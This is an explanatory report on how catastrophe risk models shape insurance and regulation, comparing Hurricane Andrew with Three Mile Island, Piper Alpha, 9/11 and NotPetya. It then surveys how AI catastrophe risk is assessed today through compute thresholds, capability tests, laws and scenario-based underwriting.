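If every insurer relies on the same model, one error can ruin many of them at once. Heinrich and colleagues tested this with a computer simulation of insurers, reinsurers, customers and catastrophe bond investors. The simulated world has four regions and 20,000 properties. Each firm uses one risk model to decide how many properties it can safely insure, and premiums rise when the industry is short of capital.

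Every model in the simulation is wrong by design. The models are equally good overall, but each underestimates the risk by a factor of two in a different region and overestimates it by the same factor in the other three. In one setting all firms use the same model, and in the others they divide evenly between two, three or four models. Heinrich and colleagues ran each setting 400 times, using the same set of disaster sequences for every setting, so differences in the results come from the number of models and not from luck.

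They counted how often more than 10% of all firms failed at once. They also repeated the exercise with firms holding only as much capital as their models called for, instead of twice as much.

| Models in use | Mass failures, normal margin | Mass failures, half margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 10,323 |

With the normal margin, going from one model to four cut mass failures by 63%. The total number of firm failures barely changed, so the benefit came from spreading them out. The number of uninsured properties fell by about half, because firms with different models were willing to insure in different places. Insurance premiums rose by 0.9%, and reinsurance became about 1.6% cheaper.

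In the second column, an industry with four models and thin capital had more than twice as many mass failures as one with a single model and the normal margin, so model diversity did not make up for thin capital. Doubling the margin worked so well partly because it roughly offset the models' error, which was also a factor of two. In reality, nobody knows the size of the error in advance.

Heinrich and colleagues describe an "entirely hypothetical world" that they matched to real markets only in broad terms. Its most important simplification is that no two models share a weak spot, although real models were not designed to differ in this way.

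### Errors that models share

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and an insurer fails if its model is. If all insurers use the same model, there is a 10% chance that they all fail. If they are split evenly among four models whose errors are independent, they all fail only if all four models are wrong, which has a 0.01% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Diversity does not reduce the average number of failures in this example, which is 10% of insurers either way. With four models there is a 34% chance that at least one is wrong, in which case usually a quarter of the industry fails. The benefit is that the other insurers survive to pay claims and sell new policies. This also explains why the simulation had fewer mass failures but about as many occasions on which some firms failed.

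Real catastrophe models do not make independent errors, because they share a storm record and much of their science. Suppose the shared record might mislead all four models at once, and each model can also go wrong by itself, but each model's total chance of being badly wrong is still 10%.

| Chance that the shared record misleads all four | Chance that all four are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
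| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared error makes total failure a hundred times more likely than it would be with independent models. The shared error then accounts for almost all the danger, and a fifth model based on the same record would hardly reduce that danger. Miller's range for rare losses was wide only because the record was short, which suggests that the shared part of the error is large.

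The Bermuda survey also mixes two kinds of diversity: several models within one company, and different models across companies. An insurer that averages two models usually gets a better estimate, because some of their errors cancel out. But if all insurers average the same two models, they all get the same estimate with the same remaining error. The industry is safest against a common failure when different companies use different models, but some companies would then have to give up a better estimate of their own, and no single company has much reason to do that. Heinrich and colleagues argue that regulators should reward diversity, and they blame the European Union's certification rules for pushing insurers towards a few outside vendors.

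### What disagreement costs

Different models can give very different answers. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke, 2017) compared five models used to set Florida's insurance prices. According to Dusseau and colleagues, the models' 95% confidence bands for the 1-in-100-year hurricane ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. Weinkle and Pielke challenge the common demand that insurance prices reflect the "true" risk, which assumes that science can measure the risk accurately and that the measurement should settle the price. Under that assumption, disputes about who should pay for living on the coast become technical disputes about models.

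Flood models disagree too, although they can look accurate when averaged over the whole country. The federal flood programme prices its policies with models from Verisk (AIR's successor), RMS and a third firm, KatRisk. Dusseau and colleagues compared these models with the programme's claims from 1978 to 2024. For each $1,000 of cover, the models predicted an average loss of $1.80 a year, and claims averaged $1.74. But claims since 2000 averaged $2.37, so the models are 24% too low against the more recent record. The gaps are wider for firms outside this group. KCC's estimate for Florida was about one-thirteenth of other firms' estimates, and First Street's national estimate was about twice the others.

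Homeowners pay more when the models disagree. Heitfield estimated that a tenth less disagreement would save them $50 to $90 a year, using data for 560 Florida ZIP codes that are home to 76% of the state's people. For each ZIP code, Heitfield took the expected yearly hurricane loss from each of the seven approved models and divided the standard deviation of the seven estimates by their average. In 2021 this measure averaged 31%. For a $400,000 house with the average risk, the models' average estimate of the expected loss would be about $1,700 a year, and a typical model would differ from that by about $530. Heitfield then compared disagreement with the average premium in each ZIP code in 2019 and 2021.

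Places where the models disagree may have other features that raise premiums, such as the risk of another kind of disaster. Heitfield partly addressed this by using several vendors' revisions to their models between the two years, which changed the amount of disagreement within a ZIP code while most of its other features stayed the same. The $50 figure, about 1.5% of the premium in a typical ZIP code, relies only on these changes. The $90 figure, about 2.7%, also uses differences between ZIP codes. The lower figure is safer because it is less likely to reflect features the study did not measure.

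The data cannot show whether insurers charge extra because they dislike uncertainty or because they pick the most pessimistic model to justify a higher price. The second explanation becomes more plausible as regulators approve more models. If estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 31% of the average, the highest of two will be about 17% above the average, on average, and the highest of seven about 42% above it. An insurer that can pick any approved model therefore tends to gain room to raise its price as more are approved, even if the average estimate stays the same.

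Heitfield's finding and the simulation's can both hold, even though in the simulation four models made the industry safer and premiums rose by less than 1%. The simulation could not have produced Heitfield's effect because its premiums depend on how much capital the industry has, and no simulated insurer charges extra for uncertainty or picks a model to impress a regulator. Heitfield measured prices but not insurer failures. If both findings hold, homeowners pay every year for a variety of models that mainly protects them in a disaster.

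Regulators may be able to keep much of the protection at a lower price. Heitfield suggests they could require insurers to base requests for price increases on a blend of the approved models. Insurers would then gain nothing from picking the highest estimate, but could still use different models to decide how much property to cover and how much capital to hold. If insurers charge more because they dislike uncertainty, a blend would help less, though part of the extra premium would then be a margin against the models being wrong. Averaging the seven models also would not correct the error they share, because they are all built on the same storm record.

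## Whether other first disasters had the same effect

The pattern was drawn from Hurricane Andrew, so Andrew cannot also be used to test it. Anyone looking for a disaster that fixed an industry's methods would probably pick Andrew, because few industries have changed so completely. The change also had several possible causes: AIR had a model on sale, its estimate came close to the final bill, reinsurers could insist on modelled losses, and more hurricanes followed. One case cannot show which of these mattered, or whether insurers would have adopted the models within ten or fifteen years anyway, as computers became cheaper and the coast more crowded.

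Four other disasters offer a rough test: the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and the 2017 NotPetya cyber attack. For each, the questions are whether a method existed beforehand, whether the disaster seemed to prove it right, who then required it and how soon, what it left out, and whether people still use it.

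### Three Mile Island

Early American regulators judged nuclear reactors without calculating probabilities. They listed accidents that engineers thought credible, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and required a plant's designers to show that it could withstand each one. Several attempts to calculate accident probabilities failed. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), General Electric tried in 1953 to calculate the chance of a disaster from the chances of the small failures leading up to it. The company gave up within a year, partly because its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. In 1965 a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion a year, and officials decided that such numbers were no help.

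In 1972 the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead a much larger attempt. His team published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975. Engineers now call its method probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with a possible fault, such as a leaking pipe, trace how the plant's safety systems could then work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

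Suppose a plant has a small leak once in 100 years on average, and either of two backup pumps can keep the core cool. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in 10,000, so a leak damages the core once in a million years. But if a maintenance crew's repeated mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, both fail about 1.1 times in 1,000, and a leak damages the core about once in 90,000 years, eleven times as often. The result depends heavily on shared causes of failure, which are hard to estimate.

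Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operator errors were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that had worried designers. Critics attacked the numbers, and the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the reviewers praised the method and the list of accidents, but concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and warned its staff against using the figures uncritically. An NRC history describes probabilistic risk assessment as dead for the two months between that decision and the Three Mile Island accident.

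On 28 March 1979 a cooling pump stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. This misled the operators, who shut down pumps that the core needed. Part of the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by operator error and contained by the reactor building, much as Rasmussen's study had led people to expect. But his team had examined a reactor from a different manufacturer, and it had not listed a sequence in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. Even so, a presidential commission and the NRC's own investigators both urged more use of the study's method, and it became harder for critics to argue against it.

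The accident gave much less support to the study's low probabilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, compares two early estimates of how often a serious nuclear accident would happen. Insurers had estimated one in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and a government report had estimated one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Over 400 reactor-years, the chance of at least one serious accident is 63% at the insurers' rate and 2% at the government's, so an accident favors the insurers' rate by about 32 to one. The two groups may have defined a serious accident differently, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the accident was evidence against the low estimates that probabilistic risk assessment had produced, though it rescued the method.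 Hurricane Andrew had likewise done little to support AIR's storm frequencies.

The NRC was slow to take up probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). In 1984 NRC staff put the uncertainty in a typical estimate of the likelihood of core damage at about a factor of ten. For accidents that began with a fire, flood or earthquake, the true figure could be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to search for its own weak points, and it strongly encouraged probabilistic assessments but accepted other methods. It adopted a general policy of using probabilistic assessment in 1995, 16 years after the accident, and even then as a complement to the older rules.

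Nuclear companies used the method in the hope of preventing new regulations. Bartel describes a programme they started in 1981, which concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely and would do less harm than earlier studies had estimated.

Other procedures then came to depend on the assessments, as they had on hurricane models. Since 1998, plant owners have had official guidance on using the assessments to support licence changes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that the NRC also uses them to decide when to send a special inspection team and how seriously to grade a violation.

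The method that came before the Three Mile Island accident has proved at least as durable. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), probabilistic assessment is still largely a supplement under the two older sets of licensing rules, the first of which dates from 1956. The NRC made it central only in Part 53, a third set of rules that it completed in March 2026, 47 years after the accident. Part 53 is optional. Applicants who choose it can also use other systematic methods, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

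Probabilistic assessment might have recovered without the accident. Saul Levine, who had helped to run the Reactor Safety Study and later headed the NRC's research office, was already planning work to fill the study's gaps, and German engineers produced a similar study. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that because the method eventually succeeded, histories of it have a "narrative of inevitability". The accident clearly sped up the recovery, but nobody can say by how many years.

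### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea. The fire burst high-pressure pipelines, which fed it more gas, and 167 people died, most of them from fumes in the accommodation block.

Britain's earlier offshore disaster was the collapse of an exploration rig called Sea Gem. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, recalls that it led to a law in 1971 and then to several sets of detailed regulations. Those rules lasted about twenty years, until a much worse disaster discredited them. A later disaster can apparently undo what a first one establishes.

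The replacement was already in use on land. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso, Italy, released dioxin. European governments then made operators of dangerous plants report their hazards. Britain applied these rules onshore from 1984, but not offshore.

A safety case goes further than those reports because the operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risk to workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in November 1990 that every offshore installation be required to have a safety case accepted by the regulator. The government immediately agreed to all 106 of his recommendations. It made the regulations in 1992, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an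 accepted safety case.

Cullen also recommended quantified risk assessment, the oil industry's name for calculations much like Rasmussen's. British and Norwegian regulators, consultants and oil companies had told the inquiry that it worked. But the disaster had not tested it, because nobody had an estimate for Piper Alpha to compare with the outcome, as insurers had with AIR's faxed estimate of Andrew's losses. The inquiry found that nobody had properly evaluated the platform's hazards, which is a reason to assess risks but weak evidence that a particular calculation gets them right. The fire probably started when high-pressure condensate reached a temporary fitting by mistake. Pape (1992) acknowledges in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* that average failure data may leave out rare, serious breaches of the rules.

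Pape, who worked for the offshore regulator, sets out one numerical test. Each platform needed a refuge where people could gather during a fire, and the yearly chance of the refuge failing within an hour had to be below 1 in 1,000. Suppose an analyst estimates that a threatening fire has a 1 in 50 chance each year and that the refuge would fail in 1 of 25 such fires. The yearly chance of failure is 1 in 1,250, and the platform passes. A second analyst who puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 30 gets 1 in 750, and the platform fails the test. With so few large fires on record, neither analyst could easily prove the other wrong.

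Whewell ran the offshore division of the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that reviewed the safety cases. In *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, Whewell reports that companies then hired consultants, who wrote long numerical arguments that platform workers could hardly use. Two experts could reach different conclusions from the same data, and a company could adjust the assumptions to get the answer it wanted. Some companies used a low risk estimate as a reason not to make further improvements, much as the American nuclear companies had done.

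HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated that the industry would spend £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the new rules by the end of that year, and reported evidence that risk had fallen substantially. But that evidence came from figures in the companies' own safety cases, so it depended on the same calculations whose value was in question. Surveyed managers generally liked the safety case, although some were sceptical about the effort that went into the numbers.

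In 2005 HSE removed the specific requirement for quantified risk assessment but kept the safety case. Analysts still use the calculations, mainly to compare options. This is the clearest example among these cases of a regulator removing a requirement that a disaster had helped to create. It was probably easier than changing a hurricane model, because a single regulator had imposed the requirement and companies were tired of it. Changing a hurricane model also changes an insurer's capital and prices, whereas hardly anyone offshore stood to gain or lose money from the refuge figure.

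### Terrorism after September 2001

Ordinary commercial insurance policies in the United States covered terrorism until September 2001, according to Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026). Insurers generally did not charge separately for it. Hardly anyone had been estimating the risk, so the attacks proved no forecaster right. Reinsurers then stopped offering terrorism cover, and Trout and colleagues describe how the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded airlines.

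The firms that sold hurricane models were also selling terrorism models within about two years of the September 11 attacks. The new models had the same structure, but used a list of possible attacks instead of a list of possible storms. Engineers can calculate fairly well what a truck bomb would do to nearby buildings, but the firms relied largely on the opinions of counter-terrorism specialists to estimate how likely each attack was in a given year.

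Those chances also change when people respond to them. Suppose an attacker is equally interested in two towers, and each has a 1% chance of being attacked each year. If one tower hires guards and the attacker gives up on it, the other tower's chance may rise to 2%, although nothing about it has changed. By contrast, putting storm shutters on one house does not make a hurricane more likely to hit the house next door.

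In late 2002 Congress created a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and shares their losses. If an attack costs the industry more than $200 million, each insurer pays its own losses up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant kinds of policy, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $700 million loss would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government charges insurers nothing in advance.

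None of this arithmetic requires the probability of an attack, which probably explains why terrorism models never became as influential as hurricane models. After 2001 the government in effect became the largest reinsurer, and unlike the reinsurers after Andrew, it did not ask for an exceedance probability curve. Insurers still use terrorism models, often to add up how much property they cover near a likely target, which doesn't require probabilities either. The US capital charge for catastrophes does not cover terrorism.

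Congress created the government programme as a temporary measure but has renewed it four times. In 2026 both chambers voted to extend it for another seven years, but with different thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). On 5 October the House had still not acted on the Senate's bill.

### NotPetya

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped computers at companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Many property policies did not mention cyber attacks, so insurers had been covering a risk they had never priced, which the industry calls "silent cyber".

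According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Lloyd's of London responded with a requirement, in place by 2020, that property reinsurance contracts state clearly whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. The lasting rule therefore concerned the wording of contracts, and insurers could comply without calculating anything.

Modelling firms had begun selling sets of cyber scenarios shortly before NotPetya, and fuller catastrophe models followed. There seems to have been no counterpart to AIR's fax. Cyber models also have less history to draw on, because software and attackers change within months, while hurricane records remain useful for decades.

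Insurers could have pooled their claims to make up for the short record, but they kept the data to themselves for years, and large insurers formed a joint data company only in 2021. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, pushed prices up sharply in 2020 and 2021. Insurers responded by agreeing on minimum precautions for their customers, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could have spread these precautions much earlier if reinsurers and market bodies had pressed for them.

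Cyber reinsurers had the power to demand more. Insurers pass them about half of all cyber premiums, so they are at least as important in this market as property reinsurers were after Andrew. But no cyber model yet has the official standing that Florida gives hurricane models. That may change, since the national capital rule also came long after Andrew.

### Comparing the five

| Disaster | Method ready before? | Did it seem to prove the method right? | Who required it, and when? | What did it leave out? | Still in use? |
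|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes, though the NRC had partly disowned it | Partly: the right kind of accident, but not the exact sequence | The NRC encouraged it from 1988 and adopted a general policy in 1995 | At first, most fires, earthquakes and human error | Yes, beside older rules |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Yes, on land | No, it was untested | The British government, in 1992 | Rare breaches of rules; conditions on each platform | Safety case yes; duty to quantify risk ended in 2005 |
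| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Yes, on sale since 1987 | Yes for damage, barely for frequency | Reinsurers almost at once, Florida from 1996, US capital rule in 2017 | Losses beyond the 1-in-100-year figure | Yes, and spreading to other hazards |
| September 2001 attacks | No | No | No general requirement | Reliable probabilities; attackers' reactions | Yes, as an optional tool |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Early scenarios only | Apparently not | No general requirement; Lloyd's required clear wording by 2020 | A long, shared record of losses | Yes, but not settled |

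In all three cases where a method entered the rules, someone had developed it before the disaster. This is partly inevitable, since officials under pressure to act can hardly require a method that doesn't exist. But they also didn't look far for alternatives. The offshore rules drew on the safety reports that chemical plants already wrote, and Florida's commission has only ever reviewed computer simulations. Having a method ready seems to matter more than whether it is right. Rasmussen's numbers had been discredited by the time of Three Mile Island, but no rival had a fuller account of how reactors fail.

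To become standard, a method also needs backing from someone who can withhold something companies need. Reinsurers could withhold cover, and the NRC and HSE could withhold permission to operate. Terrorism modellers lost that backing when the government took on the risk without charging for it. The cyber case suggests that this power is not enough, because reinsurers have it there but have not settled on one model.

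A risk method can take hold without repeated disasters, although they seemed important after Andrew. American nuclear plants have had no second core meltdown since Three Mile Island, and British platforms have had no second Piper Alpha, yet risk methods took hold in both industries. Repeated disasters are not enough either, since cyber attacks happen constantly and no method has taken hold there. The nuclear and offshore industries had recurring decisions, such as licence changes and new platforms, that gave someone a reason to run the calculation again, as yearly renewals do in insurance.

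Once people rely on a method, repeated events probably matter more for correcting it. The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 exposed errors in the damage estimates. Nuclear regulators had no run of meltdowns to learn from, so they studied near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes a review of 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979 that found 52 significant events. Those events provide far more evidence than one accident, although the analysts still had to calculate how close each had come to damaging a core.

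The order of adoption also differed. After Andrew, private companies in insurance came to rely on the models before officials wrote them into national rules. In the nuclear and offshore cases, regulators adopted the methods first and companies followed. This may help explain why Britain could drop its requirement so easily, since fewer private contracts depended on it, but that is a guess from two or three examples.

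Terrorism and cyber are the clearest evidence against a general rule that a first disaster fixes a field's risk method. If any lasting change counted as support for the rule, including the federal insurance programme or the Lloyd's wording requirement, the rule would be almost impossible to disprove, because almost every great disaster leaves some lasting change.

On a generous reading, Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha both count as lock-in, which makes two of the four new cases. If only 10% of first major disasters fixed a field's method, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing two or more in a sample of four. If 90% did, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer. Four cases can therefore rule out "almost never" and "almost always", but they can't narrow the range much further.

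The five cases are not a fair or independent sample. They are famous partly because they changed things, and historians are less likely to study a disaster that left an industry's methods untouched. The cases also influenced one another. The same vendors built the hurricane, terrorism and cyber models, and HSE had used quantified risk assessment extensively in the nuclear industry before applying it elsewhere. The evidence is therefore more useful for seeing how lock-in happens than for estimating how often it does. The cases mostly show that a method can enter the rules within a few years if it is ready beforehand and a powerful party demands it, even when the disaster has hardly tested it.

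## How AI risk is assessed before a first catastrophe

If earlier disasters are a guide, the methods most likely to become standard after a first major AI catastrophe are the ones people use or propose now. As of December 2026, there are four main kinds. Governments decide which models need attention by how much computation went into them. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. Researchers have proposed writing detailed disaster scenarios and asking insurance underwriters to put numbers on them. Insurers are working out which AI losses their policies already cover, and have begun to exclude some.

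### The 10²⁶ line

Developers train a model by running a very large number of simple calculations on specialised chips. They can work out the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 30,000 chips running for 96 days will do about 10²⁶ calculations.

An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, a law on the most capable general-purpose models, uses the same threshold to define a "frontier model". The law took effect in January 2026 and counts the operations used in any reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations,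 above which regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk. They can also designate models below the threshold as posing one.

The computation threshold is convenient for lawmakers because developers do the counting, a company knows before a training run starts whether it will cross the threshold, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. The threshold is based on evidence that more computation has generally produced more capable models, but this holds only while training methods stay the same. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

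Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stated on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning.

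Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The company is probably still covered, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models meets the definition. But a company that had trained only models outside the definition would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

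backslashN worried about international agreements too. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods freely, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. The less computation a dangerous model needs, the more clusters inspectors have to watch. Another forum member replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the line may still catch the models that matter most.

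OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to measure models in November 2026. Each company would adopt common limits on "perplexity" and other measures. Perplexity is how unsure a model is when it predicts the next piece of text, which it learns to do in the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure as someone guessing evenly among eight options. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

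Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same perplexity could have very different abilities.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is meant to avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do. A developer describes a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, and decides what level of it would call for extra safeguards. It then tests each new model and adds the safeguards if the model reaches that level.

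Developers write the thresholds and run most of the tests. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test some models. Developers, regulators and lawmakers rely on the results.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its risk thresholds. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had slowed one of its own models for this reason before. A company's own threshold can therefore delay its work and cost it money.

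The company can also rewrite its thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its power to control them, but Axios reports that it dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic worried that less careful rivals might carry on while it paused. That worry is reasonable, but it means that a threshold enforced only by the company gets weaker as competition increases.

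Some tests are also too easy for current models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability were too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

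Test results also depend on how much computation evaluators let a model use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that tests run under the usual limits understate what models can do, especially on cyber tasks. If an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, has a 10% chance of solving a problem in each hour of work, it will solve 19% of such problems within two hours and 88% within twenty. A developer that stopped testing at two hours could place the agent below a threshold that it would cross for anyone who paid for a longer run.

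Outsiders often cannot check a developer's conclusions. METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Florida's reviewers of hurricane models also keep trade secrets confidential, but unlike METR, they can reject a model.

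A model that crosses a capability threshold may not cause harm, and the tests don't estimate how likely harm is or how much it would cost. Developers sometimes use the results to build a fuller argument, much like the safety cases that British law requires for oil platforms. Even these arguments fall well short of an estimate of a 1-in-100-year loss.

Anthropic has also proposed measuring the company instead of the model. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators track the figures from inside the company.

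### What the law already requires

SB 53 makes large developers follow their own thresholds but does not tell them where to set them. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as one incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation. The developer must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

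In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk in advance, test their models against those levels and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also estimate how likely and how severe any harm would be, but they can do so in words instead of numbers.

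*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US states and foreign governments are converging on published frameworks of this kind. There is little evidence that these frameworks prevent harm. California has required them by law for less than a year, and developers write most of their content.

The US Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but on 4 December 2026 it had three serious bills before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

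| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

Any of these bills would put capability tests into federal law. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The White House has moved faster, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would largely turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

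### Scenarios with numbers attached

None of these rules requires anyone to calculate the expected cost of an AI disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), by a group led by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, proposes a way to do it. The group argues that the hardest step is listing what could go wrong, which comes before estimating the odds. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and has to find out how often a new drug causes it, but nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI.

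The method has three stages:

1. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might have stopped them.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and the first team writes more scenarios.

Part of this already exists for terrorism. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, at a set time and with a set wind. Each insurer had to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if the bomb went off, but not the chance that it would. Carpenter and colleagues would ask for both, and for many more scenarios.

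Catastrophes can be divided into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the third group into the second. This is meant to prevent the mistake made by insurers who assumed before Hurricane Andrew that no hurricane could cost more than $7 billion. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for this mistake of judging future risks only by past ones.

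The mathematics starts from a formula that also suits hurricanes:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and each Z is the cost of one catastrophe. The average annual loss is calculated the same way as for the four storms. Suppose underwriters consider three AI scenarios, with yearly chances of 2%, 1% and 0.2% and costs of $2 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Together they add $0.34 billion to the average annual loss. An estimate from past events alone would be zero, because none of the three has happened.

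If the writers then think of a fourth scenario, with a 0.5% chance and a cost of $30 billion, the average rises to $0.49 billion, even though only their list has changed. The average therefore depends heavily on which scenarios they think of, much as RMS's later hurricane forecasts depended on which statistical models it gave its experts.

The method can also lower an estimate. A story about an AI catastrophe may be frightening because it is vivid, yet require five things to go wrong in sequence. If each has a 30% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 1 in 400. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to calm some fears in this way. They also advise separating the writers from the underwriters, presumably so that writers do not drop a scenario because it seems unlikely and underwriters do not grow attached to a story they helped invent.

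Asking for so much detail creates a problem, because the chance of a bomb at one particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero. An underwriter has to treat the scenario as an example of a class of events and estimate the chance of the whole class, and two underwriters may define that class very differently.

Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model that, under certain assumptions, gives better estimates than relying on past events. That is a reason to try the method, but it does not show that underwriters can put sensible probabilities on AI disasters. The four scientists who estimated hurricane rates for RMS had a century of storm records, and some of them still came to doubt the result. Analysts could instead multiply failure rates along each path to harm, as nuclear engineers do, but they have no long record of how often AI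 safeguards fail.

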